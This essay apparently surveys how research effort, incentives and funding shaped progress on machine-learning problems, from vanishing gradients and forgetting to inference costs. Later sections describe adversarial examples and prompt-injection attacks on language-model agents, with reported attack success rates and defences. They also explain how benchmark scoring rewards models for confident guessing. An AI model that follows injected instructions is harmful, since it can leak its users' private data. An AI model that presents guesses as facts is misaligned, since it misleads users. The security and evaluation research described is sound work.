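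By 1994 the problem had a name, a precise statement and a simple test, but few people worked on it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised Hochreiter's thesis, recalls in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that it motivated all of his group's research on deep learning through the 1990s and 2000s. But by the early 2000s many machine learning researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which had tidier mathematics and worked well on the small data sets of the time.

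The main fixes arrived in two bursts after an early start:

| Year | Fix | How it helps | Where the work was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Long short-term memory (LSTM) | A memory cell carries information forward by addition, so the factor at each step can stay close to 1 | Munich and Lugano |
| 2010 | Better initialisation | Random starting weights have a size that keeps signals and gradients steady from layer to layer | Montreal |
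| 2010–2011 | Rectified linear units | The new curve has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input | Toronto and Montreal |
| 2015 | Batch normalisation | The network rescales the numbers inside each layer as it trains | Google |
| 2015 | Residual connections | Each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it | Microsoft |

Residual connections are the easiest to check by hand. If a block turns an input *x* into *x* + *F*(*x*), it multiplies the gradient by 1 plus the slope of *F*, so a slope of zero leaves the gradient unchanged. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft used residual connections to train a 152-layer network. They thought that initialisation and normalisation had already solved most of the vanishing gradient problem, and that they were solving a related one, in which very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on their training data.

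Nearly all of these fixes take only a few lines of code, but a short fix can still be hard to find, and in the 1990s few people could have tested one on a network large enough for it to matter. The long wait for them may therefore not have been due to neglect.

### What brought the effort back

The best-known explanation is hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software, whatever its merits. She argues that most components of deep learning had existed for decades before the field accepted it, and she attributes the delay largely to CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and a CPU spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

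In the 1980s, a series of essays argued that neural networks would need machines that did many calculations in parallel. Hooker describes several attempts to build parallel computers, but most of those that became operational were designed for logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI. One was the Connection Machine of 1985, whose maker went bankrupt after funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. Chips made for neural networks did not last either, because they had no consumer market to fund each new version. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, far more than an academic with a promising idea could raise.

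People who played video games paid for the hardware instead. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network needs, and researchers began using them for this in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

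A result from 2010 supports her. Dan Cireșan, working with Schmidhuber and others, trained ordinary networks with several hidden layers to read handwritten digits and set a record on a standard benchmark. They trained for a long time on GPUs, using many altered copies of the training images and none of the new remedies for vanishing gradients. Faster computers had made that problem tolerable before anyone solved it.

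A second explanation is that the field acquired a shared test that doubters had to accept. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network trained on two GPUs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers who had never trusted neural networks could see that gap without accepting any of the theory. Within months Google bought the small company the three had formed.

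A third explanation is that a few stubborn people, including Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, kept neural network research going while it was unfashionable. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme under Hinton that brought the three together. Their students did much of the work on initialisation and rectified units.

All three explanations apply to the 2012 entry, so they are hard to separate, but the dates help a little. Researchers had run neural networks on GPUs since about 2004, so suitable hardware alone was not enough, although the early chips were awkward to program. The benchmark alone was not enough either, since other methods won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011. The persistent researchers had been at work for two decades, so persistence alone was also insufficient. Hooker's own reading fits these dates better than the title of her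 essay does. She argues that a breakthrough needs several conditions to hold at once.

Most of the money came after deep networks had succeeded. University groups did the work on initialisation and rectified units before 2012 with modest funding, and companies contributed normalisation and residual connections once they could see that deep networks were valuable. A company deciding in 2005 whether to fund work on vanishing gradients would have had to guess that better training would matter, that somebody else would supply the chips, and that enough labelled data would exist.

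There is no record of how many other ideas needed suitable chips and never got them. Hooker discusses capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help image classifiers handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. Their operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on the GPUs and other accelerators now in standard use. Capsule networks might have disappointed anyway. Hooker concedes that it is hard to say how an idea would have fared on different hardware, and the same doubt applies to her main example. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about today's language models. Chip designers now optimise for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all of these models, and this may make it harder for alternatives such as text diffusion to compete.

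### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, then to add two. It learned the new sums easily but quickly began getting the old ones wrong. They called this catastrophic interference, though most people now call it catastrophic forgetting.

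A network with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input, and both weights start at 0. Task A is to answer 1 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights to 0.5, which gives the right answer. Task B is to answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second at 0.5, because the second has no effect on task B. Given task A again, the network answers 0.5 instead of 1.

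The network had room for both tasks, since weights of 0 and 1 would solve them. But training on task B did not push the second weight up to compensate. If the program had mixed some examples of task A in with task B, it would have reached those weights.

Mixing in old examples, known as rehearsal or replay, was among the first remedies for forgetting, and researchers were studying versions of it by the mid-1990s. Interest grew again after deep learning became popular. In 2017 a group led by DeepMind published a method that estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. Others trained a second network to generate imitations of the old data, for cases where nobody had kept the originals. Researchers have since applied this idea to language models, which can generate their own rehearsal examples, as in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026).

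It is less clear how much all this achieved. In 2020 Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania tried a deliberately simple method on the field's benchmarks. The method stored a balanced sample of examples as they arrived and, before each test, trained a new network from scratch on that sample. It matched or beat most of the specialised methods it was compared with. As in research on recommender systems, researchers had reported progress for years without a fair comparison with a simple method. In November 2026 researchers were still trying to diagnose the trade-off between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones, in papers such as *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*.

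The Transformer article *Teaching AI to learn* reports that forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as it was in the toy networks of the 1980s, and cites some evidence that larger models may forget more. Developers therefore freeze a model's weights when they release it, so a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake does not change the model itself.

Companies have instead found several ways to avoid the problem:

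- They mix old training data in with the new, which works because they still have the old data, but costs more than training on the new data alone.
- They freeze the main model and train a small set of extra weights on top of it. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is cheap and suits small changes better than large ones.
- They put new information into the text that the model reads before answering. Some models can take in a million or more tokens (words or parts of words) at once.
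- They store notes and documents in a database and have the model look things up. Meta researchers introduced a version of this in 2020, and Transformer reports that mostly academics took notice at first, because companies were busy making models bigger.

These workarounds are good enough to sell, and they make a real solution less valuable, much as an earlier drug reduces the market for a vaccine.

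### Who pays for continual learning now

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning after release without losing what it learned earlier. Forgetting is the main technical obstacle, but not the only one. A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people who wanted to corrupt it.

Several start-ups raised money for continual learning in 2026. In April, NeoCognition (2026), founded by researchers from Ohio State University, announced $40 million for agents that become specialists on the job. In May, Trajectory raised $15 million with support from Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). In Europe, kausable raised €12 million in July (Tech.eu, *kausable raises €12M to rethink how AI learns*, 2026). Noeri, a start-up with a similar aim, raised the largest sum, $110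 million, in November (Wheatley, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, 2026). Together the four raised $165 million and €12 million.

Much of that money will not fund work on forgetting itself. Trajectory takes open models, collects the cases in which they fail a customer and periodically retrains them on those failures. For one of its first clients, which makes customer service assistants, it studies the conversations that an assistant had to hand over to a person. This is useful engineering, but it is closer to frequent updating than to a model that learns as it works. Kausable wants to avoid forgetting altogether by training a model once, on abstract patterns of cause and effect, so that it can learn a new task from a few examples without changing its weights. A funder adding up investment in "continual learning" would count both companies.

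No large laboratory appears to publish what it spends on the problem. Google has published the most visible research. Its Titans design, from December 2024, places beside a frozen main model a small memory network whose weights change whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, goes further by letting different parts of a model update at different speeds.

Researchers at the laboratories have disagreed about how much a deeper fix is worth. Transformer quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying he has evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, by then running his own company, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that continual learning is a major bottleneck. Others doubted that a deeper fix is needed, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, who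 expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case for that last view. Training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions, so it hardly matters that a model needs about a million times as much data as a person. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a developer could try to fit the equivalent of those six months into the text a model reads. Someone who believes this has little reason to fund research on changing weights after release, and declining to do so need not be short-sighted.

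For now, workarounds meet most of the need for continual learning. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in current agents as entirely text-based, with software inserting notes from large collections when they seem relevant. The inserted notes are often irrelevant, as when a question about fruit flies prompts a remark about the user's job search. According to the essay, a real solution would be an assistant whose weights change overnight and that remembers what went wrong in a task 200 days ago.

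Forgetting has attracted real investment, but mostly in the past few years and partly for workarounds. One obstacle, shared with other hard problems, is measuring success. According to Infobae, this is easy in programming and much less so in other work. A company that updates a model every night needs to know each morning whether the model has become better or worse.

### The cost of running models

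Developers pay for computing power every time a model answers, and effort to reduce this cost has been quick and very productive. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

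The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competitors and better methods bring the price down.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To try to separate the causes, they looked at the price trend for open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so competition leaves little profit margin in their price. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they attributed the remaining threefold improvement a year to better methods. Cheaper chips and thinner margins each explained less of the fall.

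*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares list prices over a longer period. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for a much better model in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or about fourfold a year, without adjusting for quality.

Several technical advances led to these numbers. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so it can be large without needing proportionally more computation. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. When Hooker wrote in 2020, chips could not take advantage of some forms of quantisation, but she correctly expected hardware makers to add support because they could see a commercial use for it.

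OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes what engineers do once a model is finished. They spread requests so that no chip sits idle. They save the results of calculations on text the model has already read, which matters when an agent resends the same history 30 times in one task. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so each correct guess saves a slow step. OpenAI's own model did much of this work, and its rewrites of the low-level programs that run on the chips helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%.

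A single 20% saving is small compared with a 13-fold fall, but independent savings multiply, so twelve of that size in a year would be enough.

The incentives are close to ideal. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on running its models and employs 50 engineers, at $1 million each per year, to make them more efficient. If the engineers cut that spending by 20%, the savings cover their annual cost in three months. Managers can see the savings on a bill, and they begin the day the change goes live. The company keeps the benefit until competitors catch up, so appropriability is high even without a patent. Success is also clearly defined as lower cost at the same quality.

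Competition then passes much of the gain to customers. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%, and pressure from low-cost Chinese companies probably contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. OpenAI had given figures for two improvements, the 20% saving and a gain of more than 15% from speculative decoding. Together those would lower costs by around 30%, so other savings or a thinner margin must account for the rest of the price cut. In September the company released successors at half the price or less, Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*. Some developers give their methods away. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* mentions a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can use to speed up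 answers by 60% to 85%.

Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, though. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall. Another pointed out that customers also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that Epoch tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the total price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning before answering.

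### How long effort took to arrive

| Problem | Identified | Large investment | Delay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | 1991 | From about 2012 | About 21 years | Largely solved |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | Research from about 2017, a group of start-ups in 2026 | 28 to 37 years | Workarounds in wide use |
| Cost of running large language models | 2020 | By 2022 | About two years | Falling quickly |

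The dates are rough. Schmidhuber's group was working on vanishing gradients from the start, so "large investment" means when many groups and companies joined in. A convenient date for running costs is September 2022, when OpenAI cut the price of its biggest GPT-3 model by two-thirds.

The starting date for running costs is also debatable. Around 1990, LeCun and his colleagues were removing unneeded weights to make networks smaller and faster, and other researchers introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. If this work counts as identifying the problem, the delay is about 30 years, similar to the delays for the other two problems. The situation changed in 2020, when a company had a large model to run and customers who paid by the token.

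Commercial effort also came fairly promptly to the other two problems, if we measure from the first commercial use. Companies invested in training deep networks within months of seeing that such networks could win at something they cared about. Forgetting mattered little to them commercially until they had chatbots and agents that customers wanted to teach, and investment followed within a few years.

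The problems in this comparison differ in difficulty as well as reward. Engineers can lower running costs in many small steps, each of which saves money, whereas preventing forgetting may need an idea that nobody has had. A quick response to running costs is therefore weak evidence of how companies would treat an equally profitable problem that allowed no partial progress.

The long delays came when the problem was still preventing a product from existing. Customers tell a company when its chatbot is slow or expensive, but in 1995 nobody could train a deep network, so there were no customers to complain. People who worked on vanishing gradients in those years had little prospect of sales and not much more chance of getting credit.

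## Adversarial examples and prompt injection, where effort brought little progress

Research on training deep networks and preventing forgetting went decades without serious funding. Neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly and deliberately to mislead a model, attracted thousands of researchers within a few years of its discovery, but they still haven't fixed it. In about 2013, researchers discovered that they could make adversarial examples for the best image classifiers of the time. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher now at Anthropic, describes a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph as a tabby cat, with 88% confidence. After changes that people could hardly see, it was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole.

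### A small problem with a clear test

Researchers settled on a simplified version of the problem that uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change all of these numbers, each by at most 8. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit.

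Researchers studied altered images, such as a picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole, because the problem was small and precisely defined, and because a model that fails even this test is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. They did not expect criminals to use such images.

Success was also easy to check in principle. A tester can use the gradient calculation that trains a network to search for changes to a picture that cause errors. This surprised Carlini, because people have to find the bugs in ordinary software one by one. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked.

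A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one, so its measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

### Nine thousand papers

In about 2024, Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that his field had, by his count, written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one small problem. He had expected better because in 2020, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had been rising in roughly a straight line, and would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk if the trend had continued. He said it had plateaued instead.

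The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how the best result changed. It scores defences with a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, and lowers a score if somebody finds a stronger attack.

| End of year | Best robust accuracy published so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

"Plateau" fairly describes 2021 and 2022 but is slightly harsh for the following two years, when gains relied heavily on scale. The record model trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

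The record of 73.71%, on a task where an ordinary classifier with no defence scores zero, still stood in mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, ranks the record-holding model first. A month later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models on this task, all dating from 2018 to 2024. Its top score is 75.28%, for a modified version of the record-holding model, but RobustBench reports that stronger attacks reduced that score to 73.10%.

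### Why so many defences failed

Many of the published defences did not work at all. Four of the 98 on the leaderboard keep less than 2% accuracy under attack. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, describes two reviews in which he and his colleagues tried to break other people's defences. The earlier one found that the vast majority of defences from a leading 2018 conference did not make models more robust. These defences had only made it harder for the usual attacks to find the changes that would fool the model.

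He expected the second review, two years later, to show clear improvement, but he and three colleagues spent two months on thirteen newer defences and broke all of them. Ten of the thirteen papers included an attempt to design an attack against the paper's own defence, which was progress. But the defences failed for the same reason as before, despite long arguments in the papers that the defences did not have that flaw.

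One cause Carlini gives is that good tests are difficult, especially for people with no training in security. Another is that there were too few expert reviewers, since each major conference was receiving between 50 and 100 defences. If half the available reviewers can recognise a weak test and each paper gets three reviewers, one paper in eight will have no reviewer who can recognise the problem. A conference with 80 defences will have about ten such papers.

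The third cause is that someone who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini thinks people with limited time don't spend it on work whose best outcome is an unpublishable paper, and he doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

Publishing only apparent improvements can make the literature very misleading, even if most researchers are careful. Suppose that 100 teams each invent a defence with a true robust accuracy of 45%, when the best existing one has 50%. Ninety teams test theirs properly, find no improvement and give up. The other ten test badly, measure 80% and publish, so every published result is wrong. In much the same way, badly tuned baselines made new recommendation methods look better than they were, until Koren and his colleagues retuned the baselines with skills from the Netflix contest.

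Reviewers made this worse by asking for too much. According to Carlini, they tended to reject a defence unless it was presented as very accurate against every kind of attacker, and basically all the papers that made such claims were wrong. Papers that defended well against a narrower set of attackers had trouble getting accepted.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. By then, outside researchers had broken more than 50 defences from top machine learning conferences and journals, often with attacks that already existed when the defence appeared. Schwinn and colleagues blame misaligned research objectives, meaning that researchers worked to raise benchmark scores without testing rigorously enough to know whether the scores reflected real robustness.

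### Effort and effective effort

Effective effort is the work that brings a problem closer to a solution. It includes a careful test showing that a promising method fails, because other people can then try something else. It doesn't include a defence that only seems to work, which may even set the field back if others build on it.

The difference matters to anyone who judges a problem's difficulty from the time spent on it. In the earlier formula for the expected wait, 1/(*pe*), *e* should include only effective researchers. If 1,000 people work on a problem but 950 of them cannot tell a real solution from a false one, the expected wait is twenty times as long as it would be if all 1,000 were effective. An outsider who estimates *p*, each researcher's chance of success, from the wait and the full headcount will get a twentieth of the true figure for the 50 effective researchers.

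So the 9,000 papers do not prove by themselves that adversarial examples are a hard problem. Better evidence comes from what happened after testing improved in 2020, when AutoAttack and the leaderboard arrived. If bad tests had been the main obstacle, robust accuracy should then have risen faster. Instead, it gained less than one point in the next two years, after gaining 22 in the previous two. The easy gains had probably run out. Researchers later moved to language models in large numbers, but that can't explain the slowdown, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

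Part of the remaining difficulty lies in the benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who set the record, showed people altered pictures that had fooled their model. From the answers, they estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full set of attacked test pictures. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of these pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model that saw them as a person does would still be marked wrong on those. The study was small, but it suggests that the best possible score is nearer 90% than 100%.

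Bartoldson and colleagues also trained models of many sizes to predict what more computing power would achieve. They estimated that reaching the human score with existing methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. More money will not solve the problem without better methods.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a reason why the old ideas fall short. They measured how many independent ways a picture can vary while a network still confidently classifies it as a cat. For an ordinary network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 20 ways. The pictures the network classifies as cats therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures, and any photograph of a dog lies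 close to one of them. Among 18 networks, those with lower numbers were more robust, but even the most robust were far above the figure of about 20 for natural photographs. This is a correlation, and it does not yet show how to train a better network.

Instead of relying on tests, researchers can prove for some networks that no change within the limit will alter the answer. One such network on the leaderboard has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32%, but it labels only 45% of ordinary pictures correctly. Schwinn and colleagues note that most such methods either fail to scale to large datasets or need far more computation.

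Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, even when the robustness is not proven. The record model mislabels about 6.3% of ordinary pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended classifier. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points when he compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. Few companies would accept that loss to stop an attack that hardly any of their customers had met. The main reward for this work was therefore academic credit, which went to new defences.

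Carlini also wonders whether the field chose too hard a problem. The attacker in the standard version can see everything inside the model and alter any pixel. He advised the alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

### The same problem in language models

Many of the same researchers now study attacks on language models. In *Position*, an ICML conference paper whose authors include Carlini, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that another decade of such work may produce no meaningful progress. They think the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

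A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. The limit of 8 on each number also has no natural equivalent, since an attacker can write anything. This makes it difficult to compare defences or prove anything about them.

Automatic testing is also weaker for text, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount and check whether the result improves, as it can with a colour value. When Rando and colleagues wrote, skilled people still found better attacks than programs did, so a defender could not trust the result of a standard automated search.

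Evaluation has become less certain too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. If a defence filters answers in the same way as the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing everything that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

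Rando and colleagues record several replies to their argument:

- The field is finally working on real security problems, so slower progress may be the price of leaving toy versions behind. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can define it exactly, but they want work that aims at scientific understanding to use smaller, formal problems.
- Layers of safeguards around a model may make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers have protected users, but the more complicated and secret a system becomes, the harder it is for outsiders to test.
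- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They think this may well be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the best ones.

I find it hard to settle the last disagreement with published scores, since the scores come from the evaluations that the paper calls unreliable.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend starting with simpler tasks, such as stopping a model from using a list of slurs, because a program can check the result. They also give the main objection, that success on a simple task may not carry over to real attacks. Image defences that resisted small pixel changes, for example, could still fail when the colours or the weather in a picture changed. With text, however, defenders can use a separate program to read a request or an answer and block it based on its meaning, an option they did not have with pictures.

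### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them as if its user had written them. The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in 2022. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), explains that a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any outside documents as a single sequence of tokens. It has no reliable way to give some tokens more authority than others.

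Prompt injection loses AI companies business, which the image of a cat misclassified as guacamole did not. An agent is most useful when it can read private data, take in outside material and send messages, but this combination also lets an attacker steal the data. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes trial projects that failed because companies had restricted their agents so much that they were no longer effective. A developer with a working fix could sell agents that do more, and the victims of an attack are often its own customers, so it should be able to capture a fairly large share of the fix's value.

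Developers do not appear to publish what they spend on prompt injection, but they are known to train models to resist it, add filters, and pay for repeated attacks on their own products. VentureBeat reports that in the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

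The safeguards clearly helped, but an attacker who could keep trying still succeeded more than half the time. This is what Rando and colleagues mean by the difference between typical and worst-case security. Even a 0.4% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

Later models did better on several tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. On coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to figures that the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took from the same report.

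That is a fivefold improvement between two models on one test, but it is hard to infer a trend from such figures. Opus 4.6 scored a perfect zero on coding in February, and the newer Opus 4.8 did worse in June, most likely because the testers used stronger attacks or different tasks.

Independent tests have also broken language-model defences, much as they did image defences. Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that outsiders would seldom break one language-model defence after another, because the work would cost too much. But SC Media reports that human attackers got past all twelve proposed defences in a study by Nasr and colleagues.

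More effort can even make a model worse. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of small variations on one attack. A company that counts the attacks it has found could then report ten times as much work even though its model had learned almost nothing new.

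Prompt injection makes it harder to attribute the failure to protect image classifiers entirely to academic rewards. Companies have had a strong commercial reason to fix this similar fault for several years. They have made many attacks less likely to succeed but have not found a way to rule them out.

Much of the practical advice now assumes that some attacks will succeed. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises September guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They want ordinary software outside the model to decide what an agent may read and do, and a person to approve any action that could cause serious harm. They say an agent should not be able to open a record that its user couldn't. They also advise against giving any one agent private data, outside material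 and a way to send messages at the same time.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL design applies a similar principle more strictly. The model proposes each action, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out. SC Media calls this a particularly strong defence but found that no mainstream agent software had adopted it. Simpler restrictions are easier to add, though Fogel warns that they are not a complete defence either. Researchers have shown attacks that work on agents with only two of the three dangerous abilities.

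## Hallucination and reward gaming, where scores rewarded the fault

Companies have had a strong reason to stop language models from hallucinating since they began selling chatbots, because a customer who catches an invented fact trusts the product less. Models improved, but in 2025 the best ones still made things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blamed this partly on the benchmarks developers used to measure progress. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

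### Facts that appear only once

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Large models rarely misspell anything because spelling follows patterns. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model can't learn it from text about other people.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often this happens. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%, because many one-off sightings suggest that many other species are still missing. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, roughly 20% of later birthdays will be new to the model. The model has learned the confident style of its training text, so it will state a date for these birthdays anyway, and that date will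 nearly always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this as a lower bound. After the first stage of training, a model's rate of false statements about such facts is at least the share that appeared once, minus three corrections. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each right one, two of the corrections total about one percentage point. The third depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match what is true. This correction is usually small too, because the first stage of training tends to make models well calibrated. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

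The bound applies only to the first stage of training, though. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers can train a model further to say "I don't know", so the bound doesn't explain why finished products still present guesses as facts.

### A score that favours guessing

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is *c* − *L*(1 − *c*), which is more than 0 only when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a 3-point penalty, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%; with a 1-point penalty, the threshold is 50%.

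Most benchmarks report plain accuracy, so both *L* and the threshold are 0. A guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and over thousands of questions some guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but perhaps less than it gave a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table apply the formula to the paper's figures.

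| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting one twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would be enough to reverse the order. If each wrong answer lost a full point, both models would score below one that refused every question, but neither was told about a penalty. A model told that it would lose 3 points for each wrong answer could decline to answer more often.

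For that reason Kalai and colleagues want each question on the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Researchers had already built many tests for hallucination, but a developer who does well on one of those and badly on ten accuracy tests still looks worse than its competitors. The developer is in the position of an employee who gets a bonus for only one of his tasks. Changing the scoring also requires cooperation, because a company that trains its model to hold back when unsure will fall in the rankings if everyone else's models guess.

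The scoring rule put developers of honest models at a disadvantage, but OpenAI could still choose whether to train for leaderboards. By its own figures, it had already released a model that declined to answer half the questions, accepting a slightly lower accuracy score.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation of hallucination entirely. They argue that transformers, the networks behind these models, represent how words go together and nothing about the world, so a model can't detect when it lacks the facts. Where the training text is thin, it fills the gap with words that fit the patterns it has learned. On this view, the model can only guess, and changing the reward changes how its answers sound but not the cause of hallucination.

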